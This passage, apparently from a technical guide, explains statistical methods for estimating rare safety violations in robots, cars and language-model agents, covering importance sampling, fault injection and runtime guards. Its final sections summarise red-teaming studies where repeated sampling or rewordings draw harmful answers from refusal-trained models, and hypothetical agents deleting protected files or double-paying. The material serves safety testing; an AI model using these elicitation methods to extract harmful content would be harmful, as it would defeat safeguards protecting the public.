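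They classified four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 m/s². But the required braking exceeded that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so earlier braking might have prevented some of them.

The only direct evidence of how often the truck crashes comes from the 2,000 random runs, which give an upper bound of 0.15% for this scenario and this error model. Despite the paper's title, neither 94.6% nor nine in 300 is an estimate of that rate. Warner and colleagues treated their curve as the worst that a sensor may do under its specification, instead of measuring the errors of real sensors, and reasoned that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This is plausible, but it assumes that a planner that copes with large errors also copes with small ones, which is not true of every autopilot.

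### Three ways to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the warehouse robot breaks the 2 m rule in one run in 10,000. The testers don't know this rate and want to estimate it with a relative error (the standard error of the estimate divided by the true rate) of 10%.

In plain sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, the testers draw the conditions of each run in the proportions found in real use and count the violations. With a rate of p and n runs, the relative error is √((1 − p)/(np)). For 10%, this requires

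n = (1 − 0.0001) / (0.0001 × 0.1²) = 999,900,

or about a million runs, which will contain about 100 violations. A hundred computers that each simulate one run per minute would need a week. If the testers stop after 10,000 runs, they have a 37% chance of seeing no violation at all. And if their proportions do not match real use, more runs will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for it. Each violation counts with a weight, which is the probability of that run in real use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf in one run in 1,000, and the robot comes too close in 10% of those runs. The testers make somebody step out in every run. Violations now occur in 10% of runs, and each has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is

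(number of violations × 1/1,000) / number of runs.

The hundred computers finish 900 runs in nine minutes. From these runs, the testers expect 90 violations and an estimate of 0.09/900, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error is √(0.9/(0.1 × 900)), or 10%.

The weights are rarely this equal. Suppose the testers also include ordinary encounters, but make them only ten times more common than in real use. A violation in one of these has a weight of 1/10, so it counts as much as 100 of the others and would more than double the estimate. If the testers happen to see none, the estimate will be too low, and the calculated error will be small because all the weights they saw were equal. Long runs make this worse because the weights from each step multiply. If a search doubles the probability of the disturbance it chooses at each of 20 steps, the run's weight is 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

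Subset simulation doesn't require testers to know in advance where the violations are. It breaks the journey to a rare violation into several steps that are each fairly common. The testers simulate 1,000 plain runs and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. Suppose all of these have margins below 1.2 m. They then make small changes to the conditions of these 100 runs to produce another 900, and accept only runs whose margins are also below 1.2 m. A further rule for accepting changes, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo, keeps the conditions in the proportions they would have in real use. Of these 1,000 runs, the testers again keep the 100 with the smallest margins, and so on until the margin reaches zero. If this takes four levels, the rate is

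0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000.

The total is 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes an application in which researchers learned the distribution of scenarios from recorded car-following traffic, gave each simulated run a risk score and worked towards crashes level by level.

The estimate from the 3,700 runs is less precise than those in the other two examples. Even if all the runs at each level were independent, its relative error would be √(4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or about 19%. In practice the error is larger because each new run resembles the one it came from.

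| Method | Runs for a relative error of 10% | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | About 1,000,000 | Test conditions in the same proportions as in real use |
| Importance sampling | About 900 in this example | Knowing where the violations are |
| Subset simulation | At least 13,300 | A margin that shrinks gradually on the way to a violation |

### Violations that the estimate leaves out

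Suppose the robot also fails to detect people at the loading door when low sun shines through it into the camera. This causes a violation in three of every 10,000 runs, which raises the true rate to four in 10,000.

The importance sampling test never reveals this, because in every run somebody steps out from behind a shelf, far from the door. The testers still report 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000, although the true rate is four times as high. The interval covers only chance variation among the kind of runs they simulated, so more of those runs would narrow it without moving it closer to the true rate.

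Subset simulation usually goes wrong in the same way. The robot keeps a normal distance at the loading door unless the sun is at exactly the wrong angle, so other runs there do not have unusually small margins. The method can find this weakness only if it appears in one of the 1,000 plain runs at the start, and there is a 74% chance that it does not. The 100 runs that the testers keep, and all later runs, will then come from blind corners and similar places. In the other 26% of cases, the estimate jumps to about 1 in 1,000 or more. Testers who use the method once will probably report a low rate with a small error, but they may notice the disagreement if they repeat the procedure several times.

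A common safeguard is to sample some of the test runs at the frequencies found in real use, regardless of the search results. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, measured the effect of omitting this safeguard. They chose which situations to test using a surrogate, a model that predicts whether a system will fail from a given starting situation. The surrogate had learned from a different version of the system, and the team regularly retrained it on the test results.

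In one of Yang and colleagues' simulated games, three pursuers have to catch a fleeing opponent within a time limit. After 150,000 tests, the researchers checked the surrogate against 200,000 situations whose outcomes they already knew.

| Share of random tests | Flagged situations that were real failures | Real failures that the surrogate flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 5.8% | 55.5% |
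| None | 34.7% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 42.2% |
| 70% | 11.4% | 52.0% |

Without random tests, the search became six times better at choosing situations that led to failure, but it could no longer predict most of the failures it had originally been able to predict. Counting only failures per test would have shown steady improvement. The same happened with a simulated walking robot, where the surrogate went from flagging 41% of failures to flagging 4.5%. In a third game the share rose slightly, from 37% to 40%, so the loss isn't inevitable. These are simple environments, and the effect may be larger or smaller for a car.

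Yang and colleagues point out that if a share of the tests are random, the search will eventually reach every kind of failure. Rare failures can take a long time to find. If the warehouse testers add 225 plain runs to their 900, they have only about a 7% chance of seeing a violation at the loading door. If they do see one, its weight is 5, and the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 220. They should not report the new estimate, because a jump that large is a sign that they need many more runs. They need about 10,000 plain runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such violation.

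### When every test is expensive

On real hardware, even 900 runs may be too many. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pairs the system under test with a cheaper substitute, such as a simulator. The substitute's failures only suggest where the real system might fail, because some result from the substitute's simplifications. The method compares the two systems where it has results from both, and relies more on the substitute where they agree. It also favours scenarios unlike those it has already tested, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure.

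In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to follow speed commands. The team had 2,000 simulated runs and 30 runs on the real robot, the first ten chosen at random. About 60% of the tests that their method selected were failures, compared with 50% for another method. In about 20% of the tests their method selected, the robot deviated severely from the commands, and the other method found no deviations that large. With only two repetitions of the experiment, the difference between 60% and 50% means little, but the severe failures are more interesting. Across four tasks, the team's method found up to twice as many failures as the methods it was compared with.

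The team also switched off parts of the method while testing a vision system that detects vehicles. Without the parts that encourage variety, 32% of the tests found a failure, compared with 24% for the full method. But the failures were much more alike, scoring 0.48 for spread, compared with 0.78 for the full method. When the method searched only for variety, the spread rose to 0.91, but only 11% of the tests found a failure. Testers who judge a search by the number of failures will therefore choose a version that finds fewer kinds of failure.

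A substitute helps only if it resembles the real system. In the vision test, the correlation between the two was about 0.5, and the substitute clearly improved the search. In a driving task, the correlation was about 0.15 where failures occurred, and the substitute made little difference.

### What engineers at a car company thought

Song and colleagues presented 17 research papers on testing driverless cars to 21 practitioners at one car company, which already used subset simulation and Markov chain methods. The engineers' main reservation was the number of parameters. Even simple scenarios have many, and the engineers could not tell which ones the researchers had varied or how the methods would work with more.

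They also doubted that some of the scenarios were realistic. A search that changes individual pixels in a camera image can make a car steer wrongly, but a real camera might never record such an image. They were more interested in a method that uses a car's braking and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situation it can still manage, then tests the car in that situation. This avoids false rejections and shows clearly whether a new version has improved. They also took seriously a study in which a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt misled the car, because they had seen clothing colours cause their own systems to miss people.

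Several methods would have been difficult for the company to adopt. Some require a chain of separate tools, and many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely alter. The engineers wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, each of which currently has its own scenarios and measures of success. One company's staff gave these opinions after a workshop, without trying the methods for the study.

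Sixteen of the 17 papers were about generating critical scenarios. Only one addressed how to argue that testing is complete, although the engineers had rated that question as one of their two most important. Researchers have evidently made more progress on finding violations than on interpreting tests that find none.

### When a search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues write that a system is deemed safe if a finite exploration finds no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is low enough. The first condition is too weak because a developer could meet it by searching badly.

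Suppose adaptive stress testing completes 10,000 runs with the warehouse robot and finds no violation. The testers can't use the 3/n formula to claim a violation rate below 3 in 10,000, because the runs were not independent and did not follow the usage distribution. If the search began with 500 runs sampled independently from that distribution, only those runs support a bound, which is 3/500, or 0.6%. The other runs show only that this search, with this budget, found no violation in the conditions it tried in this simulator.

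The value of that result depends on the number of runs, the number of fresh starts, the disturbances the search could choose and the limits on each, all of which testers should report. The smallest margin is also informative. If the robot never came closer than 3.5 m to anyone, either it is very cautious or the search was ineffective. If the smallest gap was 2.02 m and still shrinking when the budget ran out, the testers should continue the search.

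The best evidence about a search is whether it can find failures that are known to exist. Testers check a violation detector by planting runs that contain violations, whereas they check a search by planting defects in the robot's software that cause a violation only under certain conditions, which the search has to discover. Old bugs that have been fixed are good candidates because they are real mistakes. The people who set up the search should not know what the defects are.

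Suppose the testers prepare 20 versions of the robot with one defect each, and the search finds a violation in 14 of them within its normal budget. Its success rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 88%. If the testers thought there was a 50% chance that the real robot had a defect of this kind, a search that finds nothing lowers it to

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 23%.

The reduction is real but probably smaller than most people would expect from 10,000 runs without a violation. It applies only to defects about as hard to find as the planted ones. Finding a planted defect that affects a tenth of all encounters is little evidence that the search would find one that depends on the angle of the sun.

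Repeating the search from different random starts helps if it tends to get stuck, but not if the method has a systematic weakness, as adaptive stress testing seems to have had with the truck. In that case, testers need a method that works differently, such as an optimiser, a generative model or plain sampling. They can use the planted defects to check how much the second method adds. Suppose it finds 13 of the 20. If the two methods missed defects independently, together they would find about 18. If they find only 16, they tend to miss the same defects. The combined success rate is then 80%, and if both searches find nothing, the 50% falls to 17%.

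## Injecting faults to see what the system does when parts of it fail

In most of the tests so far, the warehouse robot was working properly. Its makers also need to know whether it stays 2 m from people when a sensor freezes, a message goes missing or a memory chip corrupts a number. A robot that has never broken the rule may break it at the first fault, if the part that fails is the one that kept people safe. The robot may have software for such cases, for example a routine that stops it when a camera goes dark. This software hardly ever runs when nothing has failed, so thousands of fault-free runs can leave it untested, and testers inject faults to make it run.

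### One fault in one run

A campaign starts with a fault model, which describes the faults to inject. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) defines each fault by its type, location and time of occurrence. Testers also have to decide how long each fault lasts. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent faults, which last until somebody repairs the part, from transient faults, which pass and are hard to reproduce. Intermittent faults come and go, like a loose connection that fails only at certain temperatures.

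Abboush and colleagues use eight types of signal fault. In the table, h(t) is the correct signal at time t, and the examples are for a sensor that should report a person 4 m away.

| Fault | Faulty signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | g × h(t) | 5 m, if g is 1.25 |
| Offset | h(t) + b | 5 m, if b is 1 m |
| Stuck | b | 9 m, whatever the true distance |
| Delay | h(t − τ) | The distance half a second ago |
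| Noise | h(t) + n(t) | 3.7 m, then 4.4 m, then 3.9 m |
| Packet loss | h(t) with probability p, otherwise zero or nothing | No reading |
| Drift | h(t) + d(t) | 4.1 m after an hour, 4.5 m after five |
| Spike | h(t) + s(t) | 40 m for an instant |

The effect of a fault also depends on how the software that receives the signal handles it. When a reading is missing, the robot stops if its software treats the reading as zero, but keeps driving if the software reuses the last one.

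Suppose the robot is travelling at 1 m/s. Six seconds into a ten-second run, a person appears 4 m ahead and walks towards it at 1 m/s. The testers first do a run without a fault, called the golden run. The robot starts to respond at once and stops with a margin of +0.65 m.

The testers then repeat the run but freeze the distance signal for half a second, starting at 5.9 seconds. The signal still shows an empty aisle until 6.4 seconds, so the robot responds 0.4 seconds late. The gap closes at 2 m/s, so the delay reduces the margin by 0.8 m, to −0.15 m, and the robot breaks a rule that it kept in the golden run.

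If the testers freeze the signal at 3 seconds instead, nothing changes, because the aisle is empty at that point and the frozen signal also shows an empty aisle. The testers have injected a fault but not activated it, since it didn't change anything the robot used. To notice this, they have to record the signal that the robot's software received and compare it with the golden run, not just record that the injection program sent its command.

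One golden run (a run without the fault) is also not enough if the robot behaves differently each time. In a simulator, testers can use the same random seeds with and without the fault. On a real robot, they have to repeat both kinds of run and compare the spread of margins, or they may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the fault.

### Sorting the outcomes

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, sort the results of fault injection into six classes, which also suit the warehouse robot.

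| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Equipment error | The simulator crashes |
| Invalid test | The testers cannot confirm that the signal froze |
| Hazard not met | The signal froze, but nobody came near the robot |
| Ordinary failure | The robot loses its way and does not deliver its load |
| Safe response | The robot stops 2.5 m from the person |
| Violation | The robot comes within 2 m of the person |

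Testers who ignore these differences can easily overstate their evidence. Suppose they inject 1,000 faults, activate 300 of them and see no violations. The other 700 runs were effectively fault-free, so the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1.0%, on the violation rate among activated faults. Counting all 1,000 runs would give 0.3%. If a person came near the robot in only 60 of the 300 runs, the bound for a fault during an encounter is about 5%. These figures assume that the runs were independent.

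To estimate how often a fault causes violations, testers also need to know how often the fault occurs, which they can get from repair records or the sensor's manufacturer. If the distance signal freezes once in 1,000 operating hours and fewer than 1% of freezes lead to a violation, freezes cause fewer than one violation per 100,000 hours. Testers can get the 1% figure from the experiment if they inject freezes under the same conditions in which freezes would occur in service.

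### Choosing among 250,000 faults

If the robot has 50 signals and the testers consider five types of fault at each of 1,000 time steps, a single scenario has

50 × 1,000 × 5 = 250,000

possible single faults. A hundred computers that each simulate one run per minute would need about 42 hours to try them all. With ten sizes and five durations for each fault, they would need 87 days, and this is still only one scenario.

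Perhaps very few of these faults cause a violation. In the earlier example, a half-second freeze causes one only if it starts in the last 0.17 seconds or so before the person appears, which is about 17 of the 1,000 time steps. If no other fault causes a violation, 1,000 injections chosen at random have only about a 7% chance of including any of these 17 freezes.

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, recommends fault injection when engineers integrate and test a system. According to Abboush and colleagues, fault injection is meant to analyse the system's safety and check its safety mechanisms. They describe current practice as either random, which leaves gaps, or exhaustive, which produces far too many tests. They read the standard as limiting the tests to two faults at a time.

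They propose starting from the safety requirements instead. Under one requirement, a car whose speed data are uncertain must adjust its speed to stay at least 5 m behind the vehicle ahead. The obvious fault to inject is in the speed sensor. In their best result from a single request, a language model picked the right sensors for about 96% of 97 requirements. This saves engineers some reading, but an engineer still chooses when to inject the fault, and that timing determined the outcome with the frozen signal.

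An earlier method, Bayesian fault injection, also chooses when to inject a fault. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues proposed it in *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Engineers build a probabilistic model of how the car's variables affect one another, use it to predict which faults would eliminate the safety margin, and then inject those faults. For the warehouse robot, a good model would pick out freezes just before somebody appears. But the engineers may never test a fault whose effect the model fails to predict.

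### False perceptions and flipped bits

A dirty lens, a failed chip and a badly trained model can all have the same effect on a car's perception, such as making it miss an oncoming vehicle. Nascimento and colleagues therefore inject errors, which they call hallucinations, at the point where the perception software passes its results to the software that controls the car. In one real example, an insect landed on a rear camera, and the software that combined the camera images showed a giant fly blocking the surroundings.

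The team simulated cars driving across a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed their path. They ran 8,695 simulations without faults and 9,661 with one of six types of hallucination. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift did not, but it significantly reduced the minimum distance to the nearest vehicle. A tester who counted only collisions could have judged linear drift harmless, although it might cause a car to break a rule about keeping a safe distance.

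The experiment is directly relevant to what the system must not do, because collisions are prohibited. Testers would still have to study real sensors and perception software to learn how often each error will occur.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) inject faults closer to the hardware. They run driving software on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, connected to a simulated road. This setup, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, reveals timing problems and computing errors that a pure simulation can miss. The faults include late or missing camera images, misaligned cameras and flipped bits in the processor's registers.

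The harm a fault did depended heavily on the manoeuvre. In tests that engineers prepared by hand, the software completed 97% of overtaking missions when it lost 1% of its camera images, but only 55% when it lost 10%. With the same 10% loss, it completed 94% of missions that involved following another vehicle. Flipped bits did the most damage in the control software, which acts directly on the steering and brakes, and the least in the perception software.

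FaultGene is a language model that writes fault-injection tests. Yuan and Kurdahi trained it on 600 combinations of scenario and fault, then tried it on 200 others. For a system with separate perception, planning and control software, 96% of the scenario programs it wrote compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable. Without the training, the figures were 68% and 81%, so about 55% were usable. The manoeuvres also ranked in much the same order under the generated tests as under the tests prepared by hand.

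Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. Running the tests takes as long as before, so the total time for a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 types of fault falls from 440 hours to 203.

These results measure mission success, so they provide little evidence about whether the system obeys a prohibition. A car that gives up overtaking and one that hits oncoming traffic could both fail the mission, but only the collision is prohibited. The team also kept only training examples in which the fault made the driving worse, so the generated tests cannot show how often faults do harm.

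### Robots that finish the task and break a rule

Tian and colleagues recorded violations separately from task failures. They tested two control programs for a simulated two-armed robot on six tasks, such as passing a block from one hand to the other, opening a microwave and putting a container on a plate. One program used camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, while the other also followed written instructions.

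The team injected eight kinds of fault. They hid an object in the camera image, deleted or swapped words in the instructions, moved an object, changed its friction, overrode a gripper command, delayed one arm, or made a hand release the block too early. Not every fault applies to every task and program, since only one program reads instructions and only one task involves a handover. This left 74 combinations of task, program and fault.

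In the first experiment, the team confirmed that the injected fault made the intended change in all 1,600 runs. The robot met the resulting hazard in 1,230 of these runs and failed its task without meeting the hazard in the other 370. It broke a safety rule in 699 runs. The team also carried out 1,600 runs in which the injection changed nothing, and their detector reported no violations in them. When they repeated each faulty run with the same settings, they saw the same safety-relevant behaviour every time.

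Counting only the runs in which the robot met the hazard can change how dangerous a fault appears. Moving an object and changing its friction each led to a violation in 68 of 200 runs, or 34%. But the robot met the hazard in 116 of the runs with a moved object and 166 of the runs with changed friction, so the violation rates in those runs were 59% and 41%.

Another experiment compared several ways of choosing tests, each with a budget of 600 tests. EAST, the team's own method, produced 515 valid tests and 182 violations. In 82 of those violations (45%), the robot also completed its task, so testers who checked only task success would have missed them.

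In one such run, the team changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot first released the container in the wrong place, but later finished the original task. The misplacement broke a rule that allowed an error of no more than 5 cm horizontally or 3 cm vertically. Whether it should count as a violation depends on what is in the container, since misplacing an empty one may be harmless, but misplacing one that holds boiling water is not.

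EAST was no better than random selection at finding violations. Random selection from suitable faults produced 197 violations of 39 different kinds, compared with 27 kinds for EAST. A simple rule for choosing faults produced 248 violations, but of only eight kinds. EAST had better coverage. In each of five repetitions, it generated tests for all 74 combinations and obtained valid results for 63, while random selection obtained valid results for 53 to 59. Testers who have to support a list claim may therefore prefer EAST, while those looking for unknown weaknesses may do just as well with random selection.

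### Making the guarded part misbehave

A guard, such as the simple monitor in a runtime assurance system, needs to act only when the part it guards goes wrong. If a car's driving software misses an obstacle in one run in 10,000, 10,000 ordinary runs will test the guard about once. Testers can learn much more by deliberately making the driving software go wrong.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used fault injection to test guards for a learned driving program in a simulator. Their guard detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and brakes if the program has missed one. The team recorded the program's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle in the way. The car therefore drove as if it had not detected the obstacle, and the team could test each guard against the same mistake.

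The car hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs without a guard, but in none with Synergistic Simplex or an older guard called Perception Simplex. Ten runs without a collision support an upper bound of only 26% on the collision rate, and all the runs were on a simulated road in clear daylight. Most of the confidence in the guards comes from a mathematical proof that they will stop the car in time. The proof assumes that the obstacle is stationary and tall enough to detect at its distance from the car, that the car is below a certain speed, and that the sensors work.

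These assumptions suggest further faults to inject. The driving program and the guard both depend on lidar, so a single lidar failure could impair both. Bansal and colleagues exclude sensor failures from their tests and leave them to other methods.

The team also placed an undetected obstacle in the next lane, where the car did not need to stop for it. The car completed only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex, which treats every nearby obstacle as a danger. It completed seven with Synergistic Simplex, which also uses the driving program's estimate of where the lanes are. The car had no collisions while using either guard, so counting collisions alone would not reveal the difference.

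But Synergistic Simplex is more likely than Perception Simplex to let through a dangerous command if the driving program gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong. Suppose a lane error and a missed obstacle each have a 50% chance of causing a dangerous command, and a lane error also has a 50% chance of misleading the guard. If both errors occur, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a 75% chance of a dangerous command without a guard, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex. The team treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's results. But both use the same sensors, so a dirty lens could cause both errors at once.

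A guard can also work as designed and still miss a violation because it enforces the wrong rules. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) corrupted the high-level commands of a simulated vehicle. The faulty commands could make the vehicle skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its fuel budget. They tested each guard on 108 runs with such faults.

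| Guard | Entered the restricted zone | Completed the mission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 44% |
| Checks driving safety only | 31% | 44% |
| Also predicts whether the vehicle will break a mission rule | 15% | 73% |

The driving-safety guard in the table checks for dangers such as collisions. A vehicle can enter a restricted zone without hitting anything, so entering the zone did not meet the guard's conditions for intervening.

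The mission guard halved the number of violations, but mission success is a poor measure of how well it enforced the prohibition. When Tsai and Hariri extended its look-ahead from one step to eight, mission success rose from 52% to 73%, while the violation rate stayed at 15%. In a smaller trial with a learned driving program, 25% of missions succeeded with the driving-safety guard and 75% with the mission guard. The rate of entry into the restricted zone fell only from 22% to 17%, a difference that could easily be chance with 36 runs for each guard.

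The mission guard had activated its fallback in all 30 runs that still failed. The fallback slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane, which was not enough. In nine of these runs, the guard had also detected the problem late or not at all. Testers should record separately whether a guard detected the fault in time and whether its response worked, because a better detector will not help much if the response is too weak.

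Testers should also run the guard without faults to measure how often it rejects acceptable commands, because operators may be tempted to switch off a guard that interferes too often. Tsai and Hariri's guard rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

### Lost replies and missing messages

A language-model agent depends on tools and messages that can fail, though it may have no physical sensors. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for describing tools, calling them and returning results. Testers can put a small program between the agent and a tool to delay, change or discard their messages.

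Suppose an agent has to delete old files but must never delete any of the 140 files on a protected list. The testers cut the list off after 100 names. If the agent then deletes every old file not on the shortened list, it may destroy up to 40 protected files. Testers who check only whether the old files are gone would pass this agent and fail one that noticed the missing names and stopped, although stopping was the right response.

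A lost reply can cause an agent to repeat an action. For example, an agent might tell a bank to pay an invoice and get no answer before the request times out. The agent can't tell whether the request never reached the bank or the bank made the payment and its reply was lost. Sending the request again is harmless in the first case but pays the invoice twice in the second.

Testers can easily inject the wrong fault here. The simplest way to simulate a timeout is to return an error without calling the bank's system. Then even an agent that always repeats its request will never pay twice, so the test cannot reveal the violation. To reveal it, testers have to let the payment go through and then discard the reply. If they cause 200 timeouts, half before the payment and half after it, and see no double payments, only the 100 after the payment count, so the upper bound on the rate of double payments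 is about 3%, not 1.5%.

The violation detector should check the bank's ledger, because the agent's log may show only a timeout followed by one successful payment. Developers can prevent duplicate payments by attaching a unique number to each payment, if the bank's system ignores a second request with the same number. Testers should then check that the agent reuses the number when it retries, because creating a new number for each attempt gives no protection.

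Messages between agents can also get lost, or arrive late, twice or out of order. For example, one agent might back up a database and another delete the old copy. If the second agent deletes the copy unless it is warned that the backup failed, one lost warning can lead it to delete the only copy. Making it wait for confirmation of the backup is safer, because a lost message then causes only a delay. But this design can still fail if yesterday's confirmation arrives late and the agent takes it for today's. Testers who inject only lost messages would miss that failure. Testers also need to check whether the data survived, because a count of completed backups does not show whether the agent deleted something it should have kept.

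### Faults that are unrealistic and faults that coincide

Testers learn little from a violation caused by an impossible fault. If they disable every brake on a car at once, a collision is to be expected, and it matters only if the makers claimed that the car could cope with this. A fault can also be too crude to reveal anything. If the warehouse robot's distance sensor reports −50 m, the software may reject the reading and stop the robot. A reading of 5 m when the person is 4 m away is more dangerous because the software may accept it.

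Tian and colleagues check each fault before they run it. When they skipped checking whether the simulator and robot could apply the chosen settings, the share of valid tests fell from 81% to 61%. Such checks save computing time, but a fault that a simulator can execute may still never happen in a real robot. To judge whether it could, testers need other evidence, such as repair records, recordings from service or laboratory tests of real sensors. They should hesitate to dismiss a fault as too unlikely if an attacker could cause it on purpose.

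Combined faults are much harder to cover. The 250,000 single faults in one scenario form about 31 billion pairs, and the hundred computers would need almost 600 years to try them all. Testers can safely ignore pairs of rare faults only if the faults have separate causes, since faults with a shared cause coincide more often. Suppose each of a robot's two cameras fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both cameras fail together on about one trip in a million. If 5% of each camera's failures come from a shared power supply that disables both, they fail together on about one trip in 20,000.

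The pairs of faults most worth testing are therefore those that one event could cause. Testers can look for parts that share a power supply, a cable or a piece of software, or that are placed where one knock could damage both. They can then inject the shared cause, for example by cutting the power. A limit of two faults may be too low in such cases, since one broken power supply can disable ten parts.

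Some faults coincide because nobody noticed the first one. If the robot's guard stops working in March, the robot may behave normally until its main software makes a mistake in June. To test for this, testers can disable the guard and start the robot with everything else in order. The robot should report the fault or refuse to move. If it drives off as usual, every later run depends on the main software alone until someone repairs the guard.

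## Testing language-model agents for rare prohibited actions

The makers of a warehouse robot can list most of what it will encounter, but developers of a language-model agent can't, because its input is text and people can write anything. A request may arrive in any language, with a 200-page contract attached, and the agent may then open a web page that somebody wrote to mislead it. Agent developers have no agreed equivalent of ISO 34503, which lists attributes that car engineers can use to describe an operating domain, so they have no agreed meaning for 100% coverage.

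The behavior of a language-model agent also depends more on chance. A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so an agent given the same request twice may obey a prohibition the first time and break it the second.

People also use these systems far more often than any robot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models process billions of requests a day, while a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands.

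### The rate for one prompt and the rate over many

A prompt is the text a model receives, including the developer's instructions and the user's request. If testers run the same prompt, x, many times, the share of runs with a violation approaches the per-prompt violation rate, p(x). The overall violation rate is the average of p(x) over all prompts, weighted by each prompt's frequency in the usage distribution.

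Suppose two agents each delete a protected file in one use out of 10,000. Agent A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting it on every prompt. Agent B always deletes it on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Testers who run 10,000 different prompts once each can't tell the agents apart, and for either agent they have a 37% chance of seeing no violation. But the agents need different remedies. Agent B's developers can look for the bad prompt and fix it, and until they do, anyone who knows it can cause a violation at will. Agent A has no bad prompt to find, and an attacker can eventually cause a violation by repeating an ordinary one.

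Repeating a request without changing it can reveal harmful answers that a single trial would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

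Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model gives a harmful answer. The team had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of almost every request. They estimated that the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million attempts. For the worst rewording, which meant much the same, the rate was 19%. Even an exact measurement for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when another user words it differently.

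### Forecasting the worst prompts

If an agent completes one clean run on each of 1,000 prompts, testers can claim an overall rate of prohibited actions below 0.3%. Jones and colleagues learn more from the same prompts by measuring the rate for each one. A single run usually can't distinguish a prompt with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is a warning sign, from one with a rate of 1 in a billion.

Jones and colleagues concentrate on the prompts with the highest rates of the prohibited action, because much of the risk comes from a few prompts. The worst of 1,000 prompts is roughly the top 0.1%, and the worst of 100,000 is the top 0.001%, so testers have to estimate how quickly the rate rises towards the extreme end. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, helps with this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of only three patterns, whatever the rest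 of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

They first convert each rate p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For the ten highest scores, they note what share of the prompts scored at least that high and fit a straight line:

ln(share) = a × s + b,

where a is negative. For n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, which gives s = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a rate gives the forecast for the worst prompt.

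Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the size of the exponent by the same factor when p is written as a power of ten. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a rate of 10^−4 and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of 10^−3, the exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The forecast multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase.

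| Number of prompts | Exponent | Rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 (forecast) |

The same line gives the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. It also helps testers forecast the chance of at least one violation when each prompt runs once:

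1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The probability that an agent takes a prohibited action at least once can be close to 1 even if no prompt is especially likely to trigger one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of triggering a prohibited action, that probability is 99.3%.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write prompts intended to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts per substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result for several versions of Anthropic's Claude, then compared each forecast with the actual worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. To save computing time, they measured the probability of one harmful sentence per substance, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling answers.

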